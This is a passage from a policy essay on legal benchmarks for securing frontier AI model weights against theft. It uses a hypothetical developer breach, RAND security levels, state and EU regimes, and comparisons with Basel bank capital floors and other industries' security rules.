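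The five firms' median target is SL3, so Birch fell one level short of that benchmark. SL3 protection would probably have stopped this syndicate.

Birch fell two levels short of the best practice, Elm's SL4. Cedar and Dogwood fell one level short, although either could probably have kept the syndicate out. Elm shows that at least one company can reach SL4, but it may simply have more money than the others. Best practice is therefore more useful as evidence of what a firm could do than as a duty for every firm.

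The *Alabama* award's rule of care in proportion to danger doesn't depend on what competitors do. SL2 might be enough for a model that could do little harm. If Birch's model could help design new biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would call for roughly SL4. For some future models, proportionate care could exceed anything firms do now and require SL5, the goal of IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

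This benchmark is difficult to apply because somebody has to measure the danger. In 2024 RAND called assessing large-scale risks from models a nascent field. It suggested that strong protection might apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. Under such a default, Birch couldn't justify SL2 by saying it had never tested its model for dangerous abilities.

### How competitors can change the verdict

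Suppose a sixth developer, Fir, enters the market with SL1 protection, which should stop only amateurs. The lowest practice falls to SL1. The median now lies midway between the third and fourth firms, which are at SL2 and SL3. That would be 2.5, but RAND's scale has no such level because each level stands for a kind of attacker rather than an amount of security. The judge would have to round up or down, and that choice alone would decide whether Birch was careless.

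Cedar has a clause like OpenAI's that lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. It cites Fir and drops from SL3 to SL2, which is still more protective than Fir. The median is now SL2. Birch used to fall short of the median and now meets it because of decisions at two other companies, although its own security hasn't changed.

Finally, a government requires at least SL3. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Fir have to improve, while Dogwood and Elm continue as before.

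| | Five firms | Fir joins | Cedar drops | Floor of SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Lowest practice | SL2 | SL1 | SL1 | SL3 |
| Median | SL3 | Between SL2 and SL3 | SL2 | SL3 |
| Best practice | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Care in proportion to danger | Depends on the model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

With the floor in place, the lowest practice and the median are both SL3. If Birch had still been at SL2 when the syndicate arrived, it would have been in breach whatever its competitors did. Cedar's clause would also do less damage, because no competitor could lawfully operate below SL3. But five of the six firms now do exactly what the floor requires. If their models need SL4 protection, the floor has made security across the industry more uniform, but it is still inadequate.

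A judge can prevent some of this movement by judging Birch by the industry's practice on the day of the theft. Firms then couldn't excuse Birch by lowering their standards afterwards, but the judge would still have to accept any earlier decline.

### When the least careful firm sets the benchmark

Fir alone sets the lowest-practice benchmark. It has much less effect on the median, where it counts as one firm however careless it is, and the result would have been the same if it had entered at SL2. One careless firm can't lower the median very far unless others follow it.

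The least careful firm can end up setting the benchmark in several ways:

- A court or regulator accepts "a competitor does the same" as a complete defence.
- The law holds each firm only to its own promises, as SB 53 does, and competition pushes the more careful firms to promise less.
- Several firms have clauses like Cedar's, so one weak competitor can start a general decline.
- Better practice stays secret. If nobody outside Elm knows that it has reached SL4, the hospitals can't use it to show what Birch could have done.

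The least careful firm loses this power when a court weighs the cost of a control against the harm it could prevent, as Hand did, when a tribunal asks what a well-administered government would have required, or when a regulator enforces a minimum standard. Each approach requires evidence from outside the careless firm, such as testimony from Elm's engineers or the results of a test attack.

### Seventeen banks and the same investments

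Bank capital rules have produced data on how far firms diverge when they measure their own risk. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses. The amount a bank needs depends on its risk-weighted assets, in which a safe loan of €100 might count as €20 and a risky one as €100. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, allows banks to calculate many of these weights with their own models if their supervisors approve. The rules therefore fix the ratio of capital to risk but let banks measure part of that risk themselves.

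In 2013 the Basel Committee tested how much this freedom mattered by giving banks the same hypothetical investments, so any differences in the results had to come from the banks' models or their supervisors' rules. The test, published that December in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covered 17 banks in nine countries. Over two weeks in June, the banks ran their models on 35 portfolios of shares, currencies, commodities and other trading positions. Teams of supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed.

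Two of the portfolios combined many of the others. The table shows how much capital the banks would have needed for each.

| | Simpler positions only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
| Median | €13.5 million | €15.3 million |
| Highest | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Highest divided by lowest | 2.1 | 3.1 |

One bank would have needed three times as much capital as another for identical investments, even though supervisors had approved all the models. Most of the variation came from technical choices, such as how many years of past prices to use. When the Committee adjusted one common measure of risk to remove differences in three of these choices, the variation fell by about a third.

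The benchmarks from the hypothetical theft would require €6.3 million for the full portfolio under the lowest practice and €15.3 million under the median, so the choice of benchmark would change the bank's duty by a factor of 2.4. The spread among the five AI developers therefore doesn't look exaggerated, especially since no regulator has to approve their security targets.

However, the exercise used test portfolios, so it didn't show how much results varied on the banks' actual investments. The Committee also didn't try to judge which models were right, so the bank at €6.3 million may have been careless or may have had the most accurate model.

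Results for ordinary lending were closer. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that 32 large banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. This could move some outliers' reported capital ratios up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, so two banks with the same loans and capital might report 8% and 12%. Most banks fell within a narrower range. AI developers could similarly agree that a crime syndicate is more dangerous than a lone hacker, but disagree about whether a particular defence would stop the syndicate.

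National supervisors added to the variation. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) covers an earlier exercise with 15 banks and traces about a quarter of the variation on one portfolio to the multipliers supervisors applied to banks' results. The effect was much smaller in the December exercise. Two countries could likewise adopt the same floor for weight security and enforce it quite differently.

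### The floor under the banks' models

The Committee's later reforms, published in December 2017, introduced the output floor, which limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. As Forvis Mazars' *Output Floor* explains, a bank with permission to use models calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with every method its supervisor has approved and once with standard formulas only. It must use the first figure or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher.

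Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion for each of two banks. If one bank's own models give €50 billion, it must use €72.5 billion instead. If the other, more cautious bank's models give €80 billion, it can keep that figure. The floor cuts the gap between them from €30 billion to €7.5 billion. A floor of SL3 would affect Birch and Elm in much the same way.

This works only if the floor comes from outside the firm. In its December 2013 report, the Basel Committee found that an existing floor for one complex type of trading relied on banks' own estimates. The figure behind that floor varied more from bank to bank than any other risk measure. A rule requiring "SL3 or equivalent" could fail the same way if each developer decided for itself what a crime syndicate can do. The EU Code reduces this problem by describing its minimum attacker in numbers.

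Even a floor set as a single percentage, such as Basel III's 72.5%, has been hard to apply uniformly. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) reports that the UK planned to introduce most of the Basel III package by January 2027, about nine years after the Basel Committee published it. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, new US proposals would not apply the floor to trading risks that banks may still model.

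### What banking can and can't teach about weights

The most useful practice to borrow from bank regulation is the common test. EBA (2014), a consultation paper by the European Banking Authority, explains that European law requires supervisors to compare the results of banks' models at least once a year. A regulator of AI developers could hire one team of hackers to attack each developer in turn, with the same budget, time limit and initial access. The team would try to steal a dummy file the size of the real weights. The regulator could then compare the firms without relying on their own descriptions of their security, and could publish the results without revealing the details of anyone's defences.

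The statistics behind bank models are much harder to apply here. A bank whose model predicts a 2% annual default rate on 10,000 similar loans expects about 200 defaults a year. If the true rate were 10%, it would have about 1,000 and would soon notice that its model was wrong.

A developer has no such record to learn from. A developer with a 2% yearly chance of theft has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and a developer with a 10% yearly chance still has a 35% chance. Ten years without a theft would therefore be weak evidence that a developer was careful. It would be weaker still if thieves can copy the weights unnoticed, because the record could then omit some thefts.

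Even banks have trouble estimating risk when losses are rare. In the lending exercise, the Basel Committee found that banks' estimates varied most for loans to governments, and suggested that a lack of default data might be part of the reason. EBA (2013) examined the same difficulty at European banks. The shortage is worse for model weights. RAND could count only one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, so a developer that quotes a precise probability of theft is mostly reporting its engineers' opinions.

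The banking floor also depends on a common unit, because it is set at 72.5% of a sum in euros. Security levels such as SL3 can't be divided into percentages, so a floor for weights has to describe an attacker and the test that a firm must pass. A developer also can't recover stolen weights, whereas a bank can sometimes raise more capital after a loss, so a regulator has less room to let firms fall below the floor and catch up later.

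### Who decides what in each regime

The regimes differ mainly in which decisions they leave to the firm.

| Regime | Who sets the target | Who sets the controls | Who provides the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer, above a minimum | The Code, with substitutes allowed | The developer first, then the AI Office |
| California | The developer | The developer | The attorney general, by investigating |
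| New York | The developer | The developer | State officials, with no outside audit |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | A yearly outside auditor |
| Developers' voluntary policies | The developer | The developer | The developer, with some outside reviews |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | The facility | The Commerce Department | An accredited assessor, for part of the list |
| Electricity | No common target | NERC, with FERC's approval | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC |
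| Chemicals, now lapsed | The government, as 18 security objectives | The facility, with government approval | Government inspectors |
| Nuclear plants | The regulator | Mostly the operator | The regulator, partly through mock attacks |
| US negligence law | The court, after the harm | The court, after the harm | Evidence at trial |
| Bank capital | Regulators, as a capital ratio | The bank's model, above a floor | Supervisors, who approve and compare models |

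None of the AI regimes in the table gives a public body full control of the security target. The EU Code comes closest because it sets a minimum attacker to defend against. That attacker is roughly the one SL3 should stop, so Birch's SL2 target would have been too low under the Code. Under the three state laws, Birch's promise to reach SL2 would have remained the measure of its compliance.

### Combining fixed and flexible requirements

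A regulator could prescribe which attackers developers must be able to stop and let them choose their controls, much as the US nuclear regulator does with its design basis threat. If the rule included crime syndicates, Birch could hardly argue after the theft that it had been diligent, because it had planned for a weaker attacker.

Cedar would have had a better defence if the syndicate had robbed it before Cedar lowered its target. It could have produced its designs and test results to show that it had prepared properly. Experts might still disagree about whether it had done enough, but the common test attack would show how Cedar's security compared with that of other firms against the same team.

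The Diffusion Rule used the opposite combination, prescribing the controls and letting the firm choose the target. This approach is easier to inspect, but a foreign government couldn't tell from the list of controls which attackers the firm had to resist.

A regulator could also prescribe the target and a short list of basic controls, and leave the rest to the developer. According to Mitch and colleagues, the payment card industry's security standard already specifies detailed measures but lets a business use others if it can show that they achieve the same objective. For model weights, the list might include a registry of copies and a limit on outgoing data, because firms of any size can keep a registry and an inspector can check both controls.

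The card industry's experience also shows that requiring an outside audit achieves little unless somebody checks the auditors too. Independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify businesses missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Approval can also take too long. When the US programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some federal agencies used services it had not authorised. With only a dozen or so developers to review, an AI regulator could probably avoid such a backlog, but only if it had enough specialists.

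The best of these designs for a standard that has to work across borders is probably a prescribed target and test, with only a few prescribed controls. A foreign government could compare two developers by the attackers they had to withstand and the tests they passed, without learning how either firm's network was built. Political support may be harder to find than a workable design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

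### Whether fixed rules age and favour large firms

Critics of prescribed standards argue that they go out of date, and lists of controls clearly do, as the chemical industry's ten-year-old guidance on cybersecurity showed. A target that names an attacker to defend against ages more slowly, because the protection it requires rises as AI tools make that attacker more capable. The rule would still need revision once a smaller team than the one it describes could do the same damage.

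Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for AI data centres to be easy to update. That is realistic for a technical body, but international agreements change more slowly. The nine years between a banking standard's publication and its application would be far too long for AI. Governments would do better to specify in the agreement which attacker the security must withstand and the duty to test it, and leave detailed controls to a document that engineers can revise every year.

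The other common objection is that fixed rules favour large companies. Mitch and colleagues report that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees regard the US rules on classified information and defence contractors' cybersecurity as serious barriers to government work. If SL3 protection cost $50 million a year (another invented figure), it would equal 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million.

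One answer is to exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, which would spare start-ups. But a small company can hold a dangerous model, and thieves would have good reason to target it first. If Fir is exempt because of its size, the floor doesn't apply to the firm that most needs it. For weight security, the danger of the model is a better test than the size of the company.

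Flexible rules, too, can favour large firms. Mitch and colleagues found that small health care providers struggled to write the risk assessments that flexible US rules required, because they lacked the expertise. Among banks, the freedom to use internal models helps those that can afford to build them. Forvis Mazars lists supporting competition as one aim of the output floor, because the floor narrows the gap between banks that use models and those that use the standard formulas.

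A minimum security standard for weights could also help a careful small developer, which would no longer lose business to a competitor that saved money by staying at SL1. The developer would still have to pay for the protection, but the US government could help. Where it couldn't relax its security rules for small defence contractors, it offered them free advice and training. It could similarly help small AI developers with test attacks and staff vetting while holding them to the same standard as everyone else.
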